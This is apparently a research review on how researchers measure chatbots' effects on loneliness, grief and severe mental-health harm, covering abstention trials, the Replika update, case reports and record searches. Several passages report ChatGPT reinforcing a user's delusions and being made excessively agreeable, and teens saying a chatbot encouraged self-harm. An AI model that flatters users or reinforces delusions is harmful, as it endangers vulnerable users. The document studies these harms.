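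Assigned use may also differ in kind from chosen use. A paid participant who picks a topic from a menu and stops after ten minutes has little chance to cancel plans with a friend or stay up until three in the morning. If exposure is the explanation, the difference between groups should grow with the assigned minutes and the length of the trial. A trial that randomized daily use and measured people monthly for a year could test this. But the more harm researchers expect from heavy use, the harder it is to justify assigning it, particularly to people who are already lonely. A trial that assigns a random half of existing heavy users to cut down is easier to justify.

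## What happens to scores when people stop using chatbots or lose them?

Taking a chatbot away from regular users tests the effect of an established habit, which a trial with newcomers can't do. Someone who has used ChatGPT daily for two years may have stopped asking colleagues for advice or let friendships lapse. According to Dolan's *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026), Dora Zhao and her team ran their abstention experiment partly because they were interested in sustained use.

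Stopping has effects of its own, however. Compared with people who carry on, the change in a person's loneliness score is:

change after stopping = distress at the loss + benefits that end − harms that end

Suppose a companion app has made a man lonelier by 4 points on a scale from 0 to 30. A week after he deletes it, he has recovered 1 of those points, but missing the app adds 3, so he scores 2 points worse than just before he deleted it. Three months later he no longer misses it, and he scores 4 points better than just before he deleted it. A worse score soon after stopping is poor evidence that the app was good for him. A better score at that stage is stronger evidence of harm, because distress at losing the app would have made the score worse. Harm that outlasts the use, such as a friendship that has ended, may not show up in the change in scores.

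### Two weeks without AI assistants

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI websites and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, including phones. The researchers relied on participants to report their use of other assistants on phones, and participants could lose an $80 bonus by admitting it. Undetected use would have made the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

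In the two-week group, 263 people completed the final survey, and 81.4 per cent had kept to the full break. In the one-day group, 237 completed it, and 91.6 per cent had kept to their single day. The table shows the differences between the groups, adjusted for their starting scores.

| Measure | Two-week group minus one-day group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD | 0.03 |
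| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | 0.18 SD | 0.02 |
| Social support | 0.10 SD | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 SD | 0.05 |
| Social interactions, from daily surveys | 0.15 SD | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | 0.13 SD | 0.08 |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 SD | 0.58 |

Emotional state and general wellbeing did not differ significantly, either during the break or two weeks after it.

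### How firm is the loneliness result?

Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a difference of 0.3 SD, three times the one they found. Their analysis was more precise than that target suggests because it used four surveys from the two weeks instead of only the last. The reported figures imply a 95 per cent interval of about −0.19 to −0.01 SD. Even so, a difference smaller than about 0.09 SD would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a trial like this would produce a significant result only about a fifth of the time, and that result would overstate the effect by at least three-quarters.

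Zhao and colleagues registered a plan to compare the final survey with the baseline. They report that this kind of analysis, with a correction for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. However, it is less precise. When they used a similar method for the follow-up survey, the margin of error was about 0.13 SD, so an estimate of 0.10 from the registered analysis would probably not have been significant. They also registered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses but did not adjust for testing both. The simplest adjustment, doubling the p-value, would raise it from 0.028 to 0.056.

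The follow-up result stayed significant after adjustment for multiple tests, but its interval runs from about −0.30 to −0.03, so it is not evidence that the benefit grew. It is also hard to explain why the benefit lasted. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI much less than the one-day group (a difference of 0.43 SD in time spent), which would fit a lasting benefit, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. Participants may have been describing the change they thought the break should have made. However, the estimate from the records is so imprecise (an interval of roughly −1.0 to 0.8 SD for time spent) that a drop as large as the one they described is also possible.

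Uneven dropout is unlikely to have created much of a false difference between the groups unless people left them for opposite reasons. About 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group missed the final survey. Suppose the break did nothing, and in both groups the people who left had improved more than those who stayed. They would need to have improved by about 0.86 SD more to create a false difference of 0.10 SD in that survey, which is implausible. But if people who found the long break miserable left the two-week group, while those with busy social lives left the one-day group, a gap of 0.25 SD between leavers and stayers in each group would be enough.

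Participants also knew how long they were abstaining, and the long break paid far more. Neither fact seems to have made their answers more cheerful in general, since mood and wellbeing did not differ. But they also answered 11 daily surveys about how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. Someone who has given up ChatGPT for a fortnight could easily guess from these repeated questions what the researchers hope to find.

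### Did participants really see more people?

If people really did have more contact with others, that would support the loneliness result. There are some reasons to believe they did. Counting the people they met that day left less room for interpretation than rating a feeling, and they only had to remember one day at a time. The gap between the groups also widened over the two weeks, as expected if people were gradually changing their habits.

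Still, the same people reported both their contacts and their loneliness, and they knew which group they were in. A woman who believes the break has made her more sociable may remember a chat with a neighbour she would otherwise have forgotten, and may also rate herself as less lonely. The two results would then agree because the same bias affected both. Social support is the most doubtful measure. Zhao and colleagues took it from the Lubben scale, and a fortnight is a short time to gain a friend or confidant.

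The researchers also tested whether social life halfway through the break explained loneliness at the end. More time socialising accounted for a 0.025 SD reduction in loneliness, and greater satisfaction with it accounted for 0.054 SD in a separate model. The researchers did not randomise how much participants socialised, so a shared bias could also produce these links.

In the two-week group, 41.5 per cent of participants' written answers described better social interactions, 42.3 per cent described little or no change, and 8.8 per cent described worse or mixed interactions. Only 7.7 per cent mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes.

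As discussed earlier, some people may count ChatGPT as company when they answer loneliness items. If so, losing it should have raised their scores, which would work against the finding that loneliness fell. A small real reduction in loneliness is more likely than none, but records of calls or reports from friends would make the case much stronger.

### Practical help or conversation?

The effects of the break provide little evidence about harm from conversation. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 per cent of participants, a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in their past chats. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges, such as asking a colleague for ideas. If so, a tool that answered such questions equally well without holding a conversation might have the same effect.

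The extension blocked everything at once, so the trial can't separate the effect of losing a confidant from that of losing a research assistant. Daily time spent with AI made no difference to the benefit of stopping (0.002 SD). People with older accounts benefited more, by 0.11 SD for each additional SD of account age. This fits the idea that habits build up slowly, but people who joined early may differ from later users in other ways.

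The trial also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and the most attached users would probably have wanted more money. Researchers could test the effect of conversation by blocking personal conversations for one group, blocking all AI use for another, and not restricting a third. A trial of companion apps could use the same design, with a follow-up long enough for distress at the loss to fade.

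### When a company changes the chatbot

Companies sometimes alter or withdraw a chatbot without asking its users. This creates a natural experiment, a change roughly like one that researchers would otherwise have to arrange. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app worldwide. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied with "let's change the subject". The following month, the company offered long-standing users their old companions back.

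*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, using language models to classify each as positive, negative or neutral. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day and total posts from 93 to 374, so the negative share rose from about 25 to 38 per cent. No such rise occurred around the same date in 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the season or updates in general are unlikely to explain it.

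There is less evidence about mental health. A dictionary of phrases such as "I feel alone" matched 4 posts before the change (0.13 per cent) and 63 after it (0.65 per cent). Complaints about money were far more common, with the word "refund" appearing in 321 posts after the change. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious effects such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, and in 32 of those the user blamed the changes to Replika.

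The share of negative posts on a forum can rise without anyone's mood changing, if the people who write them start posting more often. Suppose 100 people each write one post a day, and 25 of those people always write negative ones. If those 25 start writing two posts a day, the negative share rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The number of posts on the Replika forums quadrupled after the update, so this may explain some of the increase.

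The estimated increase in negative posts also depends on how researchers classify or select them. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later paper by De Freitas and his team, based on 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. In that paper, 13 per cent of posts on Replika forums were classified as negative before the 2023 update and 38 per cent after. The earlier paper's daily averages imply 25 per cent before the same update, so the estimated increase almost doubled between the two papers.

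In the ChatGPT forums, the negative share rose from 20 to 33 per cent when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had valued the older model's warmth. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai describes users who wrote about the switch as a death, including one who regretted not being able to say goodbye. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, Lai's study covered 1,482 posts from a campaign to bring the model back, and OpenAI restored it for a time.

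The posts were therefore also a protest, and strong language may have helped the protest succeed. This makes the intensity of the grief hard to judge, though it doesn't make the grief insincere. Customs for expressing feelings also differ. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78.4 per cent of those in Japanese described the loss in terms of attachment, compared with 38.2 per cent in English. Japanese users may have been more attached, or those who were attached may have been more likely to post.

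### What grief can show

De Freitas and colleagues measured grief separately from a customer's annoyance. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things and to rate, out of 100, how much they would mourn each one and how disappointed they would be. Replika scored 64 for mourning, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. For disappointment, Replika and a favourite app both scored about 75. The mourning items therefore measured something other than ordinary disappointment.

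In an experiment with 320 users of AI companions, some were randomly assigned to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100 in this group, compared with 8 among those who imagined no change. An option to restore the old companion reduced the average from 51 to 39. This is good evidence that a change of personality causes people to expect grief, but it doesn't show whether they would feel as much grief as they expect.

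None of this shows that the earlier use did harm. People grieve for friends and pets because those relationships were good for them. A widow who talks to a companion app every evening may be less lonely for two years and then miserable for two months after the company closes it. The company's decision did her real harm, but a questionnaire given in those two months would not show whether the previous two years were good for her. The same problem affects withdrawal items in dependence scales and the separation distress that Kirk and colleagues measured in their trials. As De Freitas told Boles, attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se", though it leaves users vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

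To find out whether a companion app harmed a user who grieved its loss, researchers would need to know how she fared after the grief passed. If a year later she saw more of her friends and was less lonely than when she had the app, it had probably been holding her back. If she stayed lonelier, the app may have been helping her, or it may have led her to lose friendships that she could not recover. Comparing her with similar users who kept their companions would help separate the app's effects from those of other events that year.

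Distress also depends on how the loss happens. Participants in the abstention experiment chose to stop and knew when they could start again, while Replika users lost part of a relationship without warning. Questionnaires may also miss or understate grief that users share openly in a forum with fellow users. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that other people rarely accept mourning for a machine as legitimate, so users may play down their grief because they expect to be judged.

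### Language before and after Replika

Posts can also cover the period when people start using an app. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected everything they posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The final sample had 1,984 of these users and three comparison groups: 5,849 people from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, 5,657 from forums about voice assistants, and 6,770 from general forums about films and cute animals.

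The researchers matched the groups on their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. They measured outcomes with classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise posts like those in forums for people with loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. In tests, the classifiers were right about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then calculated a difference-in-differences, which is the change among Replika users minus the change in a comparison group. The table gives the results, which are best read as percentage points of posts.

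| Type of language | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with general forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |
| Stress | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The comparison with chatbot forums suggests that an interest in AI doesn't explain the results. The difference for loneliness is roughly one extra post in 200. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the study one of the first causal examinations of its kind, but the paper itself says that the design cannot establish true causality.

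Much of the difference in loneliness seems to come from the comparison groups. The paper lists a mean difference of 0.03 for Replika users and of −0.43, −0.47 and −0.30 for the comparison groups. These appear to be changes from the first year to the second. If so, Replika users sounded about as lonely as before, while the comparison groups sounded less lonely.

Regression to the mean could produce this pattern. To match Replika users, the researchers needed film fans who had sounded unusually lonely in the first year. Some of those people had a bad year and would probably have sounded less lonely the next year anyway.

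Yuan and colleagues also treated a user's first post about Replika as the start of use, but people may first post long after they start using the app. Someone who had used it contentedly for a year might have joined a forum only in February 2023, to complain about the update. The study would then have counted their distress about the update as following the start of use. This may have happened often, because the users were drawn from posts made since January 2023.

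The topic of the posts also changed, because only in the second year could a person's posts include conversations in Replika forums, where loneliness is a common subject. A classifier trained on lonely people's posts might flag "I was so lonely before I met my Replika" even though it reports an improvement. A simple check would be to repeat the analysis without any posts from those forums.

Posts have some strengths that questionnaires lack. People write them without a researcher's prompting, the dates are exact, and a record exists from before anyone thought of studying the app. Posts can show that many users described an update as a loss, and how soon. But most users never post, and those who do are writing for an audience. Someone who stops posting may have recovered or stopped talking to anyone. To interpret posts with more confidence, researchers could ask people who donate their posting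 history to answer a depression or loneliness scale several times, and check whether their language changes when their scores do.

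## Can questionnaires find rare and severe harm?

Some people have become delusional, manic or suicidal during weeks or months of heavy chatbot use. A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Mania is a state of extreme energy, with little sleep and often an inflated sense of self-importance. The press calls many of these cases "AI psychosis", but according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most of the patients have delusions without hallucinations or disordered thinking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses "AI delusions" instead, because it describes a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

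### Why averages miss a few severe cases

Suppose a chatbot brings on a crisis of this kind in 0.15 per cent of its users. OpenAI estimates that about the same share of ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress, though the chatbot may not have caused it. If each affected user gets worse by 3 SD on a depression scale and nobody else changes, the average changes by 0.0015 × 3 = 0.0045 SD. The UK trial by Kirk and colleagues had a margin of error of about 0.05 SD, eleven times as large. A similar trial would need about 137,000 people in each group to reduce the margin to 0.0045 SD.

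Counting severe cases works better than averaging scores, but a trial of ordinary size will find very few. Among 1,000 people who get the chatbot, the expected number is 1.5, and there is a 22 per cent chance of finding none. If researchers find none, they can still work out how high the true rate might be. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a trial of n people would find no cases only 5 per cent of the time:

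(1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, so rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 people, the limit is 0.3 per cent, twice the rate assumed above. Among 10 million users, 0.3 per cent would be 30,000 people.

Even a trial that found cases would need a comparison group, because people also become psychotic or suicidal without using chatbots. If 0.15 per cent of participants would have a crisis anyway and the chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need nearly 16,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

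Trials may also leave out the people most at risk. Researchers often exclude anyone with psychosis, mania or active suicidal thoughts. They also have to respond when a participant reports wanting to die, so that person gets help an ordinary user might not. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that studies of chatbots as treatment typically include clinical oversight or safety features. However, much of the reported severe harm involved people who used general-purpose chatbots on their own.

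Four weeks may also be too short. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group by affected people, their families and others close to them. Only 64 reports gave the length of chatbot use, with a median of 12 months.

### Screening everyone for a rare condition

A short questionnaire for all users might seem a way around the problem of small trials. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, which would be very good for a self-report scale, and that 0.15 per cent of users are in crisis. Among 100,000 users, the results would be:

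| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 4,993 | 5,128 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 94,857 | 94,872 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 5,128 flagged users, or 2.6 per cent, are in crisis. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, so screening them all once would flag about 46 million people, far more than clinicians could interview. The questionnaire would need a specificity of about 99.86 per cent for half of the flagged users to be in crisis.

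The same questionnaire would be much more useful in a clinic. If 10 per cent of the patients there were in crisis, two-thirds of those it flagged would actually be in crisis. Screening all users makes sense only if the response is easy to provide and harmless to people who don't need it, such as showing a helpline number. Its results would be a poor basis for closing accounts or alerting relatives.

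As with the dependence scales, false alarms inflate survey figures. Counting everyone above the cut-off in this example would give a rate of 5.1 per cent, 34 times the true rate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If one in twenty of those who had never received such encouragement ticked that answer carelessly, as a joke, or after misreading a reply, about 4.5 of those percentage points would be false. The rest would still be alarming, but the question covers what the chatbot wrote, not whether the teenager came to harm.

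### Clinical instruments and the problem of insight

Psychiatrists have their own instruments for these states, and most of them rely on a trained interviewer.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who makes the ratings | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale | Suicidal thoughts and behaviour | A trained interviewer, though self-report versions exist | Five levels of suicidal thinking, from a wish to be dead to a plan with intent, plus attempts and preparations |
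| Peters Delusions Inventory, short version | Delusion-like beliefs in the general population | The respondent | 21 yes-or-no items; each "yes" gets ratings for distress, preoccupation and conviction |
| Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) | Symptoms of schizophrenia, including delusions | A trained clinician, after an interview and often with information from family or staff | 30 items rated from 1 to 7 |
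| Young Mania Rating Scale | Severity of mania | A clinician | 11 items |

Nobody appears to have validated any of these instruments for beliefs that people form with a chatbot. This matters for the Peters inventory, which includes an item about whether electrical devices such as computers can influence the way the respondent thinks. When psychologists wrote it in the 1990s, a "yes" suggested an odd belief, but someone who talks over every decision with ChatGPT could now correctly answer "yes".

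The Generative AI Aberrant Thoughts and Experiences Scale is the closest thing to a specialised instrument. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, based its items on the most common types of delusion. Some items describe paranoid or grandiose thoughts about AI, and others describe using AI in ways that could reinforce such thoughts. Among 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, the scale had an alpha of 0.95 and a single factor. However, the "gavagai" experiments showed that a scale can have a high alpha and a single factor without measuring anything. No clinician interviewed the respondents to see whether those who agreed with the items were delusional.

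Buck and Maheux also gave participants the brief Prodromal Questionnaire, a screening tool for early signs of psychosis, and 28 per cent scored above the cut-off. They stress that a high score is only a reason for a formal assessment. Among the high scorers, between 13.3 and 30.7 per cent agreed with each item about delusion-like experiences with AI, rates far too high to represent psychiatric emergencies. People who used AI several times a day averaged 21.8 on the psychosis screen, against 12.7 for less frequent users, but a single survey can't show whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first.

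Delusions pose a deeper problem for self-report because people who have them usually don't recognise them as delusions, which clinicians call lack of insight. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a student who became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. If a questionnaire had asked him whether he had come to believe things that weren't true, he would presumably have said no. He might also have scored very well on the WHO-5, a general wellbeing scale, because people at the start of a manic episode often feel cheerful and energetic. Such scales can therefore record the start of mania as an improvement.

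Results can depend heavily on who answers. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports, 95 from affected people and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners. Loss of insight appeared in about 22 per cent of the first-hand reports and 60 per cent of the second-hand ones. Relatives may have reported more severe cases, which would explain some of the gap. But people had to recognise that they had been harmed before they would fill in a form about it, so the first-hand group would exclude anyone still convinced by a delusion.

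Relatives also supplied crucial information in published cases. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a guarded 19-year-old whose parents reported his growing secrecy and avoidance. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages after taking away her phone. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who admit to using a chatbot may not reveal what they discussed with it. A PANSS interviewer can combine a patient's answers with a parent's account, which is not possible with a web form that only the patient fills in.

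With suicidal thoughts, the difficulty is more often that people hide them. A person may know how close they are to an attempt but not say so for fear of being sent to hospital. A skilled interviewer can notice hesitation and ask again, but some people are more honest on a form than with a stranger, so researchers would do well to use both interviews and questionnaires.

### What case reports can show about cause

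Case reports provide details that questionnaires miss, including the order of events. The student in Munkholm and Østergaard's report was in his twenties and had no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, went on to discuss deeply personal matters with it, and developed severe mania within eight weeks. ChatGPT had consistently reinforced his false beliefs. Doctors found no drug use or current physical disorder. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

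This is unusually strong evidence for a single case because the doctors ruled out several other explanations, but it can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. A first manic episode often comes in a person's twenties, with or without a family history. Mania also makes people talk more and throw themselves into projects, so the patient's heavy use of ChatGPT may have been partly an early symptom. ChatGPT could have shaped the content of the delusion, or made it harder to give up, without causing the mania.

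Other cases have more obvious alternative causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises one in which a 26-year-old woman came to believe she could digitally resurrect a dead sibling. Before her psychosis began, she had gone 36 hours without sleep and had started taking stimulants again. Aquilina's patient had a slight fever and had not slept for a week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

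Sleep loss is particularly hard to interpret because it may be part of how a chatbot causes harm. *Lost in Delusion* also describes a 30-year-old who sent or received over 1,400 messages in 48 hours, about one every two minutes. If the conversation kept him awake and the lack of sleep triggered psychosis, the chatbot was a cause. If he was awake because he was already manic, the chatbot may only have given him something to do.

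When patients recover in hospital, it is hard to tell whether losing access to the chatbot helped, because they often start medication and begin sleeping again within the same few days. Recovery is therefore weaker evidence here than it can be when a rash fades after a patient stops taking a drug. A relapse after returning to the chatbot, with sleep and medication unchanged, would be more informative.

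Collections of cases don't solve this problem, and they introduce others. Morrin and colleagues' 185 reports can't show how common harm is, because nobody knows how many people used chatbots without being harmed, or were harmed but never heard of the support group. Two clinicians read each report and identified delusions in 102, but they agreed only moderately on this (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed even less on whether the episode was the person's first mental illness (0.35). Four reports described a suicide. In most cases with a known date, the harm began between April and September 2025, soon after an update had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. But the form opened in August 2025, and people are more likely to report recent events.

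News coverage is even more selective. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm from generative AI and found that the reports concentrated on severe outcomes, especially suicides of young people. The reports often describe intense use by a vulnerable person, but journalists rarely write about vulnerable people who used a chatbot intensely and were not harmed.

A paper on "severe negative outcomes" that received attention in October 2026 doesn't supply the missing comparison either. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports that the paper links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and suicidal acts. According to the article's headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but the paper draws on existing research, so its evidence for causation is only as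 strong as those studies. There is little such research on delusions, and only 7 of the 119 articles in the scoping review dealt mainly with AI psychosis.

### Searches of psychiatric records

Health records at least come from a known number of patients, so researchers can calculate how often a harm is recorded. Aarhus University's *New research* announced a Danish study in which Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched patients' notes for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and common misspellings. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

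| | Denmark | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the search | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| What counted as a case | Any potentially harmful effect on mental health | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis, in patients with a psychotic disorder |
| Cases | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Cases of delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

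The two rates are fairly close when only delusions and psychosis are counted, though they look far apart otherwise. Six of the other Danish cases involved suicidality or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The Danish researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their condition.

Both figures probably understate how often clinicians would find such problems if they looked. Neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots, so a case was counted only if the subject came up, a clinician wrote it down, and the note contained one of the search terms. Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg" and says that part of the increase over time is probably due to greater awareness among staff.

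These are also not rates for chatbot users. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 per cent "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's figure is about five times as large, and it measures the share of users whose messages look worrying in a given week, while Bergson and colleagues measured the share of psychiatric patients whose notes, over more than three years, describe a problem. The two figures could differ or agree for many reasons, so neither supports the other.

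In Tennessee, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use seemed neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. But clinicians also look harder for a cause when treating a first episode, so they may be more likely to ask about chatbot use and record it as harmful.

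Twenty-five of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medication. Raters judged from the notes that the chatbot had brought on symptoms in a healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. These judgements are plausible but not independent evidence of cause, because the raters chose cases whose notes described the chatbot as making things worse.

Both research teams say that their results can't establish cause. Record searches could provide better evidence if clinicians asked every patient the same questions about chatbot use, including patients admitted for unrelated reasons. If people with a first psychotic episode had used chatbots much more heavily in the month before their first symptoms than similar people without psychosis, that would be stronger evidence than suggestive notes in patient records.

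### How psychotherapy trials record harm

Psychotherapy can also make some people worse, and researchers have developed ways to record this directly.

An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant's health during a trial, whether or not the treatment seems responsible. A serious adverse event involves death, danger to life, admission to hospital or lasting disability. Researchers record events in every group and compare the numbers, so nobody has to decide whether the chatbot caused a particular admission. This method suits rare, severe harm because each psychiatric admission is counted separately instead of being averaged into a group's score. It also doesn't depend on patients recognising that they are unwell, provided that researchers check hospital records or contact relatives when a participant stops answering. If researchers only wait for participants to volunteer problems,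 a trial may report no adverse events because nobody asked about them.

A deterioration rate is the share of people whose scores worsen by more than the reliable-change threshold. Estimates for adults in psychotherapy are often between 5 and 10 per cent. This measure is too imprecise to detect a harm that affects 0.15 per cent of users, because about 25 in every 1,000 people would appear worse by chance and hide the one or two real cases. Even with a comparison group and 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference in rates would be about 1.4 percentage points.

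The Negative Effects Questionnaire covers harm that symptom scales leave out. Its original version has 32 items about unwanted effects of treatment, such as new symptoms, hopelessness, stigma and becoming dependent on the treatment. Respondents say whether each effect happened, how badly it affected them, and whether they blame the treatment or something else. The items on dependence would need little rewording for chatbots. The question about blame is weaker, because someone who believes a chatbot has revealed his mission will not list that belief as a negative effect.

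Some trials of therapy chatbots report adverse events or deterioration, but others report only average symptom scores, and the Negative Effects Questionnaire doesn't seem to have become a standard measure. The scoping review found 29 studies of the risks of using chatbots for mental health support. Eighteen tested chatbots' replies to written scenarios or benchmark questions, and only one was an experiment. Scenario tests can show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous replies, but not how often real users get such replies and are harmed by them.

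According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. A trial that gives questionnaires only at the start and end could miss someone who stopped sleeping in week two and dropped out in week three. A few weekly questions about sleep, certainty and time spent alone, with a call to anyone who stops responding, would be more likely to catch the decline.

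Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale because trials are too small to reveal the rarest ones. According to a 2025 article in Psychiatric Times, there was no known systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from a support group's web form, which began collecting them two months before that article appeared.

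## Can harm be measured from the conversations themselves?

Chatbot companies store conversations with people who would never answer a survey or report a problem. Software can search these logs for signs of distress or dependence in far more people than researchers could interview. But the search only counts people who wrote certain things, and estimating harm from that count takes several uncertain steps.

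### From messages to a count of users

Researchers first define the sign of harm they are looking for. "Emotional dependence" is too vague to apply consistently, so they write a guide with examples. It specifies, for instance, whether "I don't know what I'd do without you" counts when a user writes it after ChatGPT has fixed a spreadsheet. A language model then labels each message or conversation "yes", "no" or "unsure". Researchers compare some of these labels with those of clinicians who read the same text, then use the labels to work out how many users show the sign.

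When a sign is rare, high agreement with clinicians can mean very little. Suppose two clinicians read the same 1,000 messages and each flags two, but not the same two. They agree on 996 messages, or 99.6 per cent, yet on none of the messages that matter. Two other figures are more useful. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really show the sign, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Together they correct a count:

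true share = flagged share × precision / recall

If a classifier with 20 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall flags 0.15 per cent of users, the true share is about 0.04 per cent. If its precision is 80 per cent and its recall 20 per cent, the true share is 0.6 per cent, sixteen times as high.

Even if a classifier agreed perfectly with clinicians, that would only show that its labels fit the text. A clinician who reads "I can't cope without you" has no more information about the writer's life than the classifier has. Someone would have to interview the writer to find out whether they are dependent.

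More errors enter when researchers move from messages to conversations or people. If one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation, and the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, the chance of a false alarm in a conversation of n messages is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one message being wrongly flagged is about 5 per cent for ten messages and 63 per cent for 200. People who write more will therefore look more dependent, even if they are not.

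### The classifiers OpenAI built with MIT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers that OpenAI developed for its joint research with the MIT Media Lab. Five cover broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. The other twenty detect narrower signs, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot calling the user "honey". To reduce computation, the system runs a narrow classifier only if a related broad one flags the conversation. If the broad classifier misses a conversation, the system records the narrow sign as absent.

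Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. The figure of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions" in the joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab seems to be a count of classifications. The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise judgements of single conversations.

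Most of the study concerned Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Every classifier flagged power users' conversations more often, some more than twice as often. But even among roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. For a small number of people, a classifier flagged over half of their conversations, which an average across all users would not show.

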